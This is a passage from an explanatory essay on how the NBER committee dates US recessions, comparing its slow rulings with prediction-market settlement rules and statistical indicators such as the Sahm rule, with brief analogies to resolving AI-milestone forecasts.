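Practical harm from the delay is harder to find. By the time the committee announced the recession, there had been months of bailouts, job losses and collapsing retirement accounts, and The Washington Times (2008) wrote that the committee had pronounced "what most of us already knew". The government had rescued banks without waiting for the announcement. The Dow Jones index fell by nearly 680 points that day, and the newspaper took this as a sign that the news could still move markets. This is weak evidence, because the committee had worked from statistics that investors could already see, and the index had just had a week of record gains.

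The delay did little harm because hardly anyone needed the ruling to act. A year's wait would matter much more for an AI milestone that triggers a contract term, as AGI once did in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft.

### The dates that moved before 1978

The NBER used to change its dates from time to time. Burns and Mitchell wrote in 1946 that the chronology was due for a thorough review, and by 1961 the NBER had made five small changes to its dates for the years between the wars. Romer and Romer trace three of them to a book by Mitchell that came out in 1951, after his death. The NBER moved the 1921 trough from September to July, the 1927 trough from December to November, and the 1938 trough from May to June.

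Data revisions probably explain the 1938 change. Burns and Mitchell had first chosen May because three broad series (industrial production, income payments and consumer spending) were all lowest that month. After the agencies that compiled those series revised them, production was lowest in May and June, income in June, and consumer spending in July. Mitchell gave no reasons for changing the 1921 and 1927 dates. Romer and Romer suspect that those changes came from a new list of indicators that the NBER economist Geoffrey Moore was using.

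The second round came in 1975, when NBER researchers reviewed the ten turning points between 1948 and 1970 and moved four of them.

| Turning point | Old date | New date | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trough | August 1954 | May 1954 | 3 months earlier |
| Peak | July 1957 | August 1957 | 1 month later |
| Peak | May 1960 | April 1960 | 1 month earlier |
| Peak | November 1969 | December 1969 | 1 month later |

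Here too, Romer and Romer think the researchers moved the dates because they were looking at different series. Across both rounds, five of the seven changes whose size is known moved a date by one month, and the largest moved one by three months.

In the same period the NBER sometimes treated a new date as provisional, meaning it could change until researchers confirmed it. In 1975 Moore gave November 1973 as the provisional date of the latest peak. Of the eleven measures he listed, five peaked in that month, three earlier and three nearly a year later. Moore and another NBER researcher, Victor Zarnowitz, confirmed the date in 1977.

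The committee has not changed any date since its creation in 1978, although it has repeatedly said it would correct one it found to be wrong. Ten days after announcing the December 2007 peak, the NBER reposted the announcement with a better series for manufacturing and trade sales, and noted that the date was unaffected. The committee reviewed the same peak at its April 2010 meeting and reaffirmed it.

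### The peak of March 2001

The committee came closest to changing a date in early 2004. It had announced in November 2001 that activity peaked that March, and statisticians then revised all four monthly series behind the decision. *Lessons from the Recent Business Cycle*, a chapter by White House economists in the 2004 Economic Report of the President, compared the old and new figures.

| Series | Peak in the figures of November 2001 | Peak in the figures of January 2004 |
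|---|---|---|
| Real personal income less transfers | None by early 2001; still rising | October 2000 |
| Payroll employment | March 2001 | February 2001 |
| Industrial production | September 2000 | June 2000 |
| Manufacturing and trade sales | August 2000 | June 2000 |

The original figures showed that employers had added 287,000 jobs between December 2000 and March 2001, but the revised figures showed less than a third of that. A consulting firm's monthly estimates of GDP, which the committee had recently begun to use, peaked in February 2001. The median peak date of the five series was October 2000.

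In July 2003 the committee put off any decision about the peak until December, when the Bureau of Economic Analysis was due to publish a major revision of GDP. Crutsinger (2004) reported for the Associated Press that the revision showed output shrinking at an annual rate of 0.5% in the third quarter of 2000, when earlier figures had shown growth. In January 2004 an NBER spokeswoman confirmed that the committee was considering a change to the date. Gongloff (2004) reported in *Did recession begin in 2000?* that the new date could be as early as November 2000, or only one month before the existing one, in February 2001.

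The timing was politically awkward because George W. Bush, who had become president in January 2001, was running for reelection, and a peak in 2000 would have placed the start of the recession under Bill Clinton. Frankel, who had been an economic adviser to Clinton, told the Associated Press that nobody on the committee had "even hinted at politics". Lakshman Achuthan, the director of another research institute, objected on different grounds. He told Gongloff that using a private firm's monthly GDP estimates would be a complete break with how the NBER had always dated recessions, and worried that it would reduce the emphasis on jobs.

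The White House's economists did not wait for the committee and used the fourth quarter of 2000 as the peak throughout their report. Their head, Gregory Mankiw, said the NBER was already considering an earlier date, but History News Network's *So When Exactly Did the Recession Begin?* called the decision election-year manipulation. It also noted that a further revision had moved the payroll peak back to March 2001. If the committee had switched to February because of the January payroll figures, it would soon have had to defend that date too.

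The committee left the peak at March 2001, although later research mostly favored an earlier month. In Econbrowser's *Dating business cycle turning points* (2006), the economist James Hamilton described two tests that he and Marcelle Chauvet had run using a statistical method for recognizing recessions. The method dated the start of the recession to September 2000 using the revised monthly indicators, but to March 2001 using the figures available at the time, allowing three months for early revisions. The committee therefore seems to have read the evidence correctly in 2001, before it was revised. Mankiw (2006), in *Business Cycle Dating*, quoted Hamilton and Chauvet's finding that their dates for the other recessions were within a month of the NBER's, which makes 2001 an exception. *When did the 2001 recession really start?* (2006) used another method and dated the start to November 2000,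 whichever set of indicators it applied.

The committee would probably have moved this date if it had only wanted the best fit to the revised figures. The case for moving it was not overwhelming. The committee gives most weight to two monthly series, and one of them, payroll employment, supported either February or March. But the date indicated by the other, personal income, had moved by at least five months. The lack of changes since 1978 therefore doesn't prove that every date is right. The committee waits long enough to avoid most errors, and then needs strong grounds to reopen a decision.

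### Should the committee reopen its dates?

Romer and Romer think the committee should revise its past dates. They compare a recession date to an estimate of GDP, since both are supposed to be the best available account of what happened, and nobody would want a statistical agency to stop revising GDP because it had already published a figure. They add that the existing dates do not all rest on the same criteria, since NBER researchers still used unemployment and nominal series in the 1970s. Burns and Mitchell had favored revision, but when Romer and Romer wrote in 2019, the NBER had not seriously considered it for more than forty years.

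The dates before the Great Depression are the least comparable with modern ones, and Romer and Romer think correcting them would mean almost starting over. Christina Romer proposed monthly dates starting in 1887 in a 1994 paper, and the economist Joseph Davis later proposed annual dates for 1790 to 1915, but each set relies on a single index of industrial production. It would be easier for the NBER to publish the early dates separately, with a warning. Romer and Romer would separate them at the Depression, because much better statistics begin around then.

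They offer some candidates for later dates. They estimated the probability of a recession in each quarter with a two-regime model, in which a series switches between two states with different average growth. They then checked the doubtful quarters against other evidence.

| Turning point | NBER's quarter | Quarter the model favors | Romer and Romer's assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trough of the Great Depression | First, 1933 | Third, 1932 | A judgment call, because activity recovered and then fell again |
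| 1937 peak | Second, 1937 | Third, 1937 | A good case for moving it |
| 1973 peak | Fourth, 1973 | Unclear; possibly one or two quarters later | Other data favor a later date |
| 1990 peak | Third, 1990 | Unclear; possibly one quarter earlier | Other data favor the earlier date |
| 2001 peak | First, 2001 | Second, 2001 | Other data favor the NBER's date |
| 2007 peak | Fourth, 2007 | One or two quarters later | Other data favor moving it by one quarter |

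For the postwar years, Romer and Romer used measures of slack in the model, in line with the definition they prefer, while the committee looks for falls in activity. The four postwar results therefore don't show that the committee made mistakes by its own standard. The difference also helps explain why Romer and Romer found some support for a later start to the 2001 recession, whereas Hamilton had found an earlier one.

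A new definition could remove a recession. US output fell by 12.3% between 1945 and 1946 as war production ended, but unemployment rose only from 1.1% to 4.0%, partly because many women left the labor force. The end of the war was a recession under the committee's definition, but might not be under one based on slack. Romer and Romer do not expect a new definition to add or remove any recession since 1948, and they think most changes would be small.

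The small gains from revising the dates are also a reason to leave them alone. Romer and Romer themselves value having a single arbiter, because it prevents confusion and stops people from choosing dates that suit their own agendas. Each change would give critics of other dates a reason to press for more. Users of GDP expect revisions, but newspapers and researchers shade recessions on their charts as if the dates were settled. Frankel argues that to be definitive, the committee should do its revising before it announces a date. The underlying figures may also change, as those for payroll employment did in 2004.

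The argument against revising dates is stronger for small changes than for large ones. Moving a peak by a month helps almost nobody, but presenting dates from 1890 and 1990 as one consistent series can mislead anyone who compares recessions from the two periods. Publishing the early dates separately would remove most of that problem without changing any dates.

### The euro area and Japan

The Centre for Economic Policy Research, a network of European economists, set up a committee much like the NBER's for the euro area in 2002. Its members are also academic economists who wait for clear evidence before announcing a date, but they date quarters rather than months. They can be even slower than the NBER's committee. In June 2014 they declined to declare an end to the recession that began in 2011, because the recovery was so weak. In October 2015 they placed the recession's trough in the first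 quarter of 2013, about two and a half years earlier.

Japan's Cabinet Office consults a panel of economists and announces a provisional date, then confirms or replaces it once fuller data are available. In January 2009 it provisionally chose October 2007 as the peak of the expansion that had begun in 2002. In 2011 it settled on February 2008, which lengthened the expansion from 69 months to 73.

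Provisional dates give people an answer sooner and make a later correction less embarrassing. They are less convenient for forecasters, who need a question to have one answer. A prediction that Japan's expansion would end before 2008 would have been right by the provisional date and wrong by the final one. If a body issued provisional dates for AI milestones, forecasters would need to agree beforehand which date counts.

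## Who sits on the committee, and who relies on its dates?

The committee's members are professors who study macroeconomics and business cycles. Eight members dated the April 2020 trough: Robert Hall of Stanford, Robert Gordon of Northwestern, James Poterba of MIT, Valerie Ramey of the University of California, San Diego, Christina Romer and David Romer of Berkeley, James Stock of Harvard, and Mark Watson of Princeton. Hall chaired the committee from its creation in 1978 until Ramey took over in 2024. He has since resigned from the committee, and Kristin Forbes of MIT has joined, according to the NBER's *Kristin Forbes Joins Business Cycle Dating Committee*.

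Forbes has served on the Bank of England's interest-rate committee, at the US Treasury and on the White House Council of Economic Advisers. Other members have held similar posts under presidents of both parties. Martin Feldstein chaired the same council under Ronald Reagan, and Christina Romer chaired it under Barack Obama. Membership changes slowly. The Congressional Research Service's *What is a Recession and Who Decided When It Started?* (2008) listed seven members, and four of them were still serving in 2021.

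The NBER's president appoints the members after consulting the chair of the committee and the chair of the NBER's board of directors, according to the procedure the NBER published in October 2025. When the NBER announced Forbes's appointment, it described the two chairs as approving appointments, not just being consulted on them. The president also appoints the committee's chair, with the approval of the board's executive committee, and the government has no role in appointing either the members or the chair.

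Frankel told Bloomberg News in 2022 that the committee can go years without meeting during a long expansion, and that members only call or email each other to update the questions and answers on the NBER's website. Hall made it a rule not to comment on economic data. Anyone can check the committee's statements against the six main monthly indicators, which the St. Louis Fed's data website collects on one page.

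If a downturn never becomes deep or broad enough to count as a recession, the committee leaves its chronology unchanged and normally makes no announcement. People can therefore learn from the committee that a particular year had a recession, but they have to decide how long to wait before concluding that it had none.

### Authority without a mandate

No law gave the committee its job. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, called the NBER the "generally accepted arbiter" among economists, who accept it mostly because of research that predates the committee. The economic historian Michael Bordo told Bloomberg News that Burns and Mitchell's 1946 book was "the bible on the subject", and that people respected the NBER's dates partly because they were "totally independent of government". The NBER also wasn't tied to one political side, as its founders were a telephone executive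 and a socialist economist (Daniel, 2022).

The government then made the dates easy to use by printing them in the Commerce Department's monthly publication on business cycles, starting in 1961. The publication changed its name in 1968 and became part of another of the department's journals in 1990, but the dates kept appearing throughout. Commerce never produced a competing chronology, although it compiles the GDP figures and would have been the obvious agency to do so. In 2005 one of its economists, Bruce Grimm, tested the committee's method against other measures of activity and judged it "very robust". By 2019 the end of the last recession had been the subject of a question on *Jeopardy*, which Frankel links to in *Business Cycle Dating Committee*.

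Independence from government probably helped the committee's dates become widely used, but it can't be essential, since Japan's dates are set by its Cabinet Office. The lack of a rival seems at least as important. Once researchers, newspapers and a government journal all used one list, anyone who preferred another had to explain why their recession dates differed from everyone else's.

Little in US law seems to depend on the committee's dates. Extended unemployment benefits begin in a state when its unemployment rate passes set levels. The deficit-control law of 1985 had an escape clause for slumps, which Congress tied to either a forecast of two consecutive quarters of falling output or two reported quarters of growth below 1%. The Congressional Research Service explained that policymakers who hope to soften a recession "cannot wait for an 'official' declaration", because the recession may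 be over by then.

Some betting contracts refer to the NBER, and these examples do not rule out that other private contracts or statutes do too. But so little money or power depends on the committee's rulings that interested parties have little reason to pressure its members, except around some elections. An AI committee whose rulings triggered regulations or payments would face much more pressure.

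### Two falling quarters in 2022

On July 28, 2022, BEA reported that real GDP had fallen at an annual rate of 0.9% in the second quarter, after a 1.6% fall in the first. President Joe Biden had said that Monday that the country was not facing a recession. Emmons answered in the conservative Post Millennial that two consecutive declines were a recession "by standard definitions" (*US GDP drops .9 percent in second quarter*). Partisans argued over the word "recession" for months, with control of Congress at stake that fall (The Cattle Range, 2022).

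Some coverage mixed up the two definitions. Fox Business' *GDP shrank at revised 0.6% rate in second quarter* said that back-to-back declines met the technical criteria for a recession, but then defined those criteria using the NBER's wording about a significant decline spread across the economy. It added that the NBER, the "semi-official arbiter", might take up to a year to confirm the recession. Readers could easily have concluded that the recession was already established and the committee was just slow to certify it.

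Most of the other evidence pointed to an expansion. Payrolls, retail sales and industrial production had all been solid, according to the Inquirer's *U.S. economy contracts in second quarter; data present no recession*. Goel, Herzon and Matheny (2022), economists at S&P Global, noted that GDI had risen in both quarters and that the average of GDP and GDI had edged up. Frankel had argued in articles in June and July that the country was not in recession and that a second negative GDP figure would not change that.

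Hall told Bloomberg News shortly before the July figures that he did not know whether the committee had ever declined to declare a recession after two negative quarters. It has now in effect declined to do so, since it never announced a peak in 2021 or 2022. Some economists expected BEA's annual revision that September to turn the declines into growth, which might have settled the argument, but the figures hardly changed.

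Two years later, the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *2024 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts* (2024) revised GDP for the second quarter of 2022 from a fall of 0.6% to a rise of 0.3%. This was the only quarter from 2019 to 2023 for which the update reversed the direction of GDP. Axios' *About that 2022 "technical recession"* (2024) called the two-quarter decline "a statistical illusion".

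The next year, the Bureau of Economic Analysis raised its estimate for the quarter again in *Gross Domestic Product 2nd Quarter 2025 (Third Estimate)* (2025), but the revision also complicated the argument economists had made in 2022.

| Measure, annualized change | First quarter of 2022 | Second quarter of 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| GDP, figures of August 2022 | −1.6% | −0.6% |
| GDP, figures of September 2025 | −1.0% | +0.6% |
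| GDI, figures of August 2022 | Rose | Rose |
| GDI, figures of September 2025 | +1.2% | −0.3% |
| Average of the two, figures of September 2025 | +0.1% | +0.2% |

In the 2025 figures for the first half of 2022, GDP fell in one quarter and GDI fell in the other. Goel and colleagues' observation that incomes grew throughout that period no longer holds, but their conclusion does. Output barely grew over the six months while employers kept hiring, which looks like a stall and falls well short of a significant, widespread decline. Someone who followed the two-quarter rule would have recorded a recession in July 2022 and had to delete it in September 2024. The figures may not be final, because BEA's update of September 30, 2026 reopened every quarter from the start of 2021 to revision.

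### How forecasts about recessions are settled

Kalshi and Polymarket are prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 7 cents implies roughly a 7% chance. Metaculus is a forecasting site where users compete for accuracy, and Manifold is a play-money market. All four have run questions about US recessions, with quite different rules. Kalshi publishes its own terms. The tracking sites Struct, Orrery and ClearMarket keep copies of Polymarket's terms, as does Accrue's *US recession in 2025?*.

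| Question | What settles it as yes | Role of the committee |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, length of the next recession | A length in months, so no yes or no | Waited for its announcement |
| Kalshi, "Will there be a recession?", December 2021 | One falling quarter of GDP out of four | None |
| Polymarket, second quarter of 2022 | GDP falls again after the first quarter's decline | None |
| Polymarket, 2024 | Two consecutive falling quarters | None |
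| Kalshi, 2025 and 2026 | Two consecutive falling quarters | None |
| Polymarket, 2025 | Two consecutive falling quarters, or an NBER announcement | Must announce by December 31, 2025 |
| Polymarket, 2026 | Two consecutive falling quarters, or an NBER announcement | Must announce before the first GDP estimate for the fourth quarter of 2026 |
| Manifold, 2023 or 2024 | An announcement by the committee | Must announce by the end of 2025 |

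The Metaculus question allowed the most time for the committee to rule. Tamay (2019) asked how long the next US recession would last. The question stopped taking forecasts in September 2020 but was not resolved until July 19, 2021, the day the committee announced the trough. The recession had lasted two months, while the community's forecast was 6.77 months. It had already been over for five months when forecasting closed, so the last forecasters were predicting a ruling about the past, and they still greatly overestimated the recession's length.

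Waiting suited this question because every recession ends, so the committee was bound to name a trough eventually. But a question about whether a recession began in 2022 can stay open indefinitely if it has no deadline and the committee never announces a recession.

The real-money markets have mostly avoided this problem by using GDP. Kalshi's contract has the NBER in its ticker symbol, but the terms in *NBERRECSS* give the committee no role. The contract pays if the most recent BEA estimates show two consecutive declines in GDP. It expires at ten in the morning after the release of the figures that settle it, and Kalshi ignores any later revision and pays holders within about a day. The exchange still has some discretion, because it may name a different source if it comes to doubt BEA's reliability.

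Under Kalshi's older, cruder rule, a contract called "Will there be a recession?" paid if GDP fell in any one of four quarters, according to *CFTC Regulation 40.6(a) Notification Regarding the Amendment of the RECSS Contract* (2021), a filing with the US regulator of futures markets. Kalshi presented the contract as a way for businesses to insure themselves against weak growth. It may have served that purpose, but few economists would call one slightly negative quarter a recession.

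The choice of GDP estimate can also affect whether a contract pays. Kalshi's earlier terms used the latest figure for each quarter, but its 2027 contract uses the advance estimate, the first that BEA publishes. (The two quarters of decline may start with the last quarter of 2026.) If the advance estimate shows a small decline in one quarter, BEA revises it to a small rise, and GDP then falls in the next quarter, a contract would pay under the 2027 terms but not under the earlier ones.

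### How the 2022 questions came out

Polymarket's rules for its question about a recession in the second quarter of 2022 used BEA's advance estimate and excluded later revisions. GDP fell, and Orrery's *Will there be a recession in Q2 of 2022?* shows the contract at 100 cents for yes. A related series had contracts on whether the next recession would happen by the end of a given quarter. Accrue's *Will the next recession in the US happen by Q4 2022?* shows that the contract for the fourth quarter of 2021 finished at zero and all four for 2022 finished at 100%.

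Any Kalshi contract that used the one-quarter rule and covered the first quarter would likewise have paid on that quarter's decline. A Manifold question, copied in Manifold's *Did the US officially enter a recession in 2022?*, depended instead on whether the NBER would announce a recession, which it never did.

A January 2022 forecast of no recession that year was therefore wrong on Polymarket but right by the committee's chronology. By the two-quarter rule, it was wrong for two years, then right after BEA's revision. These markets all followed their own rules, but anyone who uses their results to score forecasters, or to judge how well markets predict recessions, has to check the conditions under which each contract paid out.

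The Philadelphia Fed avoids the word "recession" in its Survey of Professional Forecasters, which the NBER and the American Statistical Association started in 1968. Each quarter, the Fed asks economists for the probability that real GDP will fall in the current quarter and in each of the next four. Anyone can check these forecasts against BEA's figures without a committee or a two-quarter rule.

These probabilities do not give the chance of a recession. If a forecaster puts the chance of a fall in GDP at 20% for each of two consecutive quarters, the chance of a fall in both is 4% if the quarters are independent and 20% if one decline always comes with the other. Declines tend to cluster, so the true figure is somewhere in between, but the survey does not collect that estimate. Like every question based on GDP, the survey question is also vulnerable to data revisions. A forecaster who was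 confident of a decline in the second quarter of 2022 looked right until September 2024, when revised data showed that GDP had grown.

### When the deadline comes before the ruling

Polymarket's rules for 2025 and 2026 are meant to use both standards, but the deadline largely determines how useful the committee's part is. If the committee had needed to announce each of the six recessions since 1980 by December 31 of the year it began, the four that began in 1980, 2001, January 2008 and 2020 would have qualified. The committee announced the 1981 peak on January 6, 1982, six days too late, and the 1990 peak almost four months too late. The 1981 recession would also have qualified if the deadline had been the end of January, when BEA normally publishes its first estimate for the fourth quarter.

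In Econbrowser's *"Recession" Odds* (April 2025), Chinn observed that Kalshi and Polymarket were giving very similar odds of a recession that year, although Polymarket also paid on an NBER announcement, and wondered whether bettors understood the difference. An extra way to win should make a contract worth at least as much, and usually a little more. But the committee takes about seven months on average to announce a peak, so it would probably have announced a recession that started after May 2025 too late to count. Bettors who knew this could reasonably have priced the two contracts almost alike.

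Manifold's *Did the US enter a recession before the end of 2024?*, which covered 2023 and 2024, gave the committee a full year after the period ended, long enough for it to have announced any of the six peaks since 1980. For traders who didn't want to wait that long, the question's creator linked to a second market that would resolve sooner, based on the first market's price at the end of 2024. Traders in the second market were betting on what other traders would believe, much as forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey predict whether a panel will agree that AGI exists.

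Any of these contracts can resolve "no" either because there was no recession or because the committee had not yet announced one. Question writers could distinguish these cases by refunding everyone when the committee has not ruled, but then people who correctly predicted a year without a recession would never get paid, because the committee announces only the recessions it finds. Forecasters of AI milestones would have the same problem with any body that made announcements only once it was sure a milestone had passed.

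The contracts for 2026 are about to test this. Robinhood's *Recession this year?* listed a contract with Kalshi's two-quarter rule at 7 cents. BEA's latest figures show GDP growing at 2.2% in the second quarter of 2026 and 4.3% in the third, so even a fall in the fourth would be a single negative quarter. Polymarket's contract could still pay if the committee announced a recession in 2025 or 2026 before BEA's first estimate for the fourth quarter appears early in 2027. If the committee decided only later in 2027 that the weak job market of late 2025 had been a recession, both contracts would already have settled as "no".

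## Could a statistical rule replace the committee?

Kalshi uses the two-quarter rule because anyone can apply it as soon as the GDP figures come out. The rule worked poorly in 2022, but economists have built better ones. Some find the highs and lows of a series, as the committee does, and others estimate the probability that the economy is in recession. To replace the committee, a rule would have to be faster without making many more mistakes. It would also have to work for recessions unlike those its designers had studied.

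### A program that finds peaks and troughs

Bry and Boschan (1971), in *Programmed Selection of Cyclical Turning Points*, turned Burns and Mitchell's method for a single series into a computer program. They wanted the dates to depend less on who was choosing them. The program starts with monthly data adjusted for seasonal swings and narrows its search in stages:

1. Replace extreme values, such as those caused by strikes, with values from a smoothed curve. A value is extreme if its ratio to the curve is more than 3.5 standard deviations from normal.
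2. Take a 12-month moving average. Mark each month that is higher than the five months on either side as a possible peak, and each month that is lower as a possible trough. If two peaks have no trough between them, keep the higher one.
3. Look within five months of each marked point for the matching high or low on a more flexible, weighted 15-month average. Drop cycles shorter than 15 months.
4. Repeat the search on an average of three to six months, using longer averages for more erratic series.
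5. Find the matching high or low in the unsmoothed data, usually within four months.
6. Discard any turning point within six months of either end of the data, any cycle shorter than 15 months, and any single rise or fall shorter than five months.

The last step makes the program slow. It cannot accept a peak until about six more months of data exist, and the committee has taken 7.3 months on average to announce one. The program is more useful for troughs, which the committee takes about twice as long to announce.

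The five-month minimum would also have excluded the 2020 recession, which lasted two months. Bry and Boschan had good reason to add the minimum for the data they had, because smoothing could make a short, sharp fall, such as one caused by a strike, look like a cycle.

Bry and Boschan did not think their program found "true turns". Its results depended on conventions, some of them arbitrary, about how much to smooth the data and how long a cycle must last. In a test on coal production, the program put a 1922 trough in April where researchers had earlier chosen July, because output had hit two similar lows. They expected researchers to overrule the program in unusual cases and asked them to explain why.

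### The two-regime model

Hamilton's model estimates how likely it is that the economy is in recession, given how fast GDP has been growing. Hamilton (2010), in *Calling Recessions in Real Time*, explains a simple version. Let y(t) be the annualized growth rate of real GDP in quarter t. The model treats it as a random draw from one of two bell curves, which have different averages but the same spread:

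- in a recession: y(t) ~ N(μ₁, σ²)
- in an expansion: y(t) ~ N(μ₂, σ²)

Nobody can directly observe whether the economy is in a recession or an expansion, but both states tend to persist. Let p be the probability that a recession continues into the next quarter, and q the probability that an expansion does. From 1947 to 2004, growth averaged −1.2% in quarters the NBER classified as recessions and 4.5% in those it classified as expansions, with a standard deviation of about 3.4 points. Recessions continued into the next quarter 78% of the time and expansions 95%.

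The calculation has two steps each quarter. The first uses the previous quarter's recession probability, P(t−1), to work out the probability of recession before the new GDP figure arrives:

A(t) = p × P(t−1) + (1 − q) × [1 − P(t−1)]

The second step updates that probability with the new figure. Here f₁ and f₂ are the heights of the recession and expansion curves at y(t):

P(t) = A(t) × f₁ / {A(t) × f₁ + [1 − A(t)] × f₂}

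Suppose GDP grows by 1%. That figure alone implies a 21% chance of recession, which is about the share of all quarters that were in recession, so it is nearly useless. But if GDP grew by 6% in the previous quarter, the chance that the economy was in recession then was only 7.4%. The first step then gives 0.074 × 0.78 + 0.926 × 0.05, or about 10%, and the weak new figure raises this only to 11%, so one poor quarter after a strong one is probably noise.

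In practice, researchers choose the two averages, the spread and the switching probabilities that make the observed GDP figures most likely, without using the NBER's dates. When Hamilton and Marcelle Chauvet did this, their estimates were close to those calculated from the NBER's classifications.

### Judging with and without hindsight

A chart of the model's past probabilities can make the model look more reliable than it would have been at the time, because the chart usually relies on information that wasn't yet available. This includes revised GDP figures, as well as averages and switching probabilities estimated from the whole period. The chart may also use later quarters to judge earlier ones. A weak quarter looks more like the start of a recession once the next two are known to be worse.

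When Hamilton and Chauvet reran the model on the figures available at each past date, it was considerably less reliable, so they recommended waiting for one more quarter of GDP data before judging any quarter. They declare a recession when the probability of recession, calculated with this delay, first rises above 65%, and declare it over when the probability falls below 35%. They date its start to the beginning of the latest run of quarters with a probability above 50%, and its end to the beginning of the latest run below 50%. The gap between 35% and 65% keeps the rule from switching back and forth over small changes.

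### Is a recession more than a convention?

Romer and Romer estimated a two-regime model on GDP growth from 1947 to 2019. Growth averaged −1.6% a year in the low-growth regime and 3.9% in the high-growth regime, with standard errors of 1.1 and 0.3 percentage points. The economy spent 14% of the time in the low-growth regime, in spells averaging 3.3 quarters. This implies that the chance of switching regimes in a given quarter was roughly 5% from high growth to low and 30% from low growth to high.

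The model identified rare, short periods in which output fell, and they mostly matched the committee's recessions. It could instead have divided the data evenly between slightly fast and slightly slow growth, with frequent switches. The probabilities were also usually close to 0 or 1, so few quarters were borderline. Models of employment and unemployment gave similar results, and averaging them with the GDP model improved the match further. Romer and Romer found the same pattern in data from 1929 to 1946 on industrial production, manufacturing employment and unemployment.

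This is good evidence that recessions are a real feature of the data rather than a category the committee created by drawing lines on a smooth curve. But the model assumes two states, so it cannot show that two is the right number. Hamilton's own model of unemployment has three: normal growth, mild recession and severe recession. The match with the committee's dates also benefits from hindsight, because Romer and Romer used revised data and the full sample.

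The model supports the category of recession better than it supports every date the committee chose. In Romer and Romer's version based on economic slack, the largest disagreement came in early 2008. The committee counts the first two quarters of that year as part of the recession, but the model gave them recession probabilities of only 21% and 43%. Unemployment rose only modestly in the first quarter, and the gap between actual and potential output hardly changed in the second. The probability was 32% for the second quarter of 2001 and 50% for each of the first two quarters of 1974. All of these quarters fall at the start of a recession, when the decline is still small.

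### Four indicators at once

GDP comes out only once a quarter, so Marcelle Chauvet and Jeremy Piger used a model of four monthly indicators. *Smoothed U.S. Recession Probabilities* lists them as payroll employment, industrial production, real personal income excluding transfers, and real manufacturing and trade sales. All four are also on the committee's list.

The model assumes that the growth of each indicator partly reflects a shared business cycle, c(t), and partly its own movements, v(i,t):

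- growth of indicator i = λ(i) × c(t) + v(i,t)
- c(t) = α(state) + φ × c(t−1) + a random shock

The number λ(i) measures how strongly indicator i responds to the shared cycle. The cycle depends on its previous value and on α, which takes one value in recessions and another in expansions. The economy switches between these states with fixed probabilities, as in the GDP model. If only factory output falls, the model can attribute the fall to something specific to that series, but if all four indicators fall together, the recession probability rises sharply. The committee similarly considers whether a decline has spread across the economy.

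Chauvet and Piger declare a recession once the probability has been above 80% for three consecutive months. They date its start to the first month of that episode with a probability above 50%. A recovery requires three months below 20%. *A comparison of the real-time performance of business cycle dating methods* (Chauvet and Piger, 2005) tests how such rules would have worked in practice, using the four series as first published, without later revisions.

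### The rules against the committee, 2007–2010

The recession that followed the December 2007 peak was the first real test for several of these models, because their designers were already publishing or circulating results. Hamilton compiled those results.

| Method | Date of the signal | Start of the recession |
|---|---|---|
| Employment in 48 states | April 3, 2008 | Second quarter of 2007 |
| Chauvet's monthly model with payroll employment | April 2008 | December 2007 |
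| Chauvet's monthly model with household employment | August 2008 | December 2007 |
| Three-state model of unemployment | September 5, 2008 | No date; 95% sure one had begun |
| Two-regime model of GDP and GDI | By September 2008 | Fourth quarter of 2007 |
| The committee | December 1, 2008 | Peak in December 2007 |
| Chauvet and Piger's rule | January 1, 2009 | February 2008 |
| Hamilton and Chauvet's GDP rule | January 2009 | Fourth quarter of 2007 |

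Two of the most carefully specified rules identified the recession a month later than the committee did. The GDP rule's recession probability was only 46.9% in October, because the figures then available showed growth of 0.9% in the first quarter of 2008 and 2.8% in the second. It rose to 88.4% in January, when the first estimate for the fourth quarter showed output falling at a 3.9% rate.

Several other models were much faster, but it would be unfair to judge a statistical rule by whichever model turned out best. Hamilton did not trust the state employment model, although it was his own and had been right early. It treated data from different states as nearly independent evidence, apart from their shared recessions, and so greatly overstated the certainty of its results. Hamilton was also wary of relying on unemployment, because its behavior changes as the population changes.

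The rules did better at the trough. In October 2009, Chauvet announced that the recession had ended that June or July. In January 2010, Chauvet and Piger's rule gave July 2009 as the likely start of the recovery, and in April 2010 the GDP rule signaled that the recession had ended in the second quarter of 2009. The committee chose June 2009 in September 2010, so these rules gave almost the same answer five to eleven months earlier.

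Their speed carried some risk. Chauvet and Piger's recession probability reached 99.2% with the September 2008 data, then fell to 16.1% a month later because industrial production and personal income had risen in October. Anyone who relied on the latest reading alone might have thought the recession was over just before its worst months. The three-month rule prevented that mistake but delayed the signal.

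### The Sahm rule

The best-known rule today uses only the unemployment rate. Claudia Sahm proposed it in *Direct Stimulus Payments to Individuals* as a trigger for sending people money early in a recession. The trigger had to work quickly, but it did not have to identify the exact month of the peak.

The formula in Sahm's *Sahm Rule Recession Indicator* compares the latest three-month average of the national unemployment rate, U(t), with the lowest such average in the previous 12 months:

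S(t) = U(t) − min[U(t−1), U(t−2), …, U(t−12)]

A reading of 0.50 percentage points or more signals the start of a recession. Suppose unemployment has been 4.2%, 4.4% and 4.6% in the last three months, and its lowest three-month average in the previous year was 3.8%. The latest three-month average is 4.4%, so the reading is 0.60 and the rule signals a recession. If the last month's rate had been 4.2% instead, the average would be 4.27% and the reading 0.47, just below the threshold.

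The rule gave a signal by the fourth month of all nine recessions since 1960, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Sahm Rule Trigger*. Each month's unemployment rate comes out early in the following month, so the signal would have come at most about five months after the peak. But the rule also gave signals in December 1959 and October 1969, before recessions had begun, and a false one in November 1976.

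The Sahm rule gave another signal in July 2024. Sahm's *Real-time Sahm Rule Recession Indicator*, which keeps the figures as they stood at the time, rose from 0.30 in March to 0.43 in June and 0.53 in July. Daniel (2024) reported in *This recession indicator is flashing red* that Sahm did not believe the economy was in recession. Shortly before the signal, Sahm had told Fortune (2024) that the rule was probably overstating labor market weakness because of the pandemic and immigration. New arrivals looking for work can raise the unemployment rate even while employers are hiring.

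The other indicators supported Sahm's doubts. Payrolls were still growing, and real personal income less transfers was 1.8% higher in June than a year earlier, as the Congressional Research Service (2024) noted. More than two years later, the committee has not announced a peak in 2024, though it has announced each peak since 1980 within a year. The signal was therefore almost certainly a false alarm. Sahm, who invented the rule, had identified it as one by using judgment, which the rule was supposed to replace.

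### Readings for 2025 and 2026

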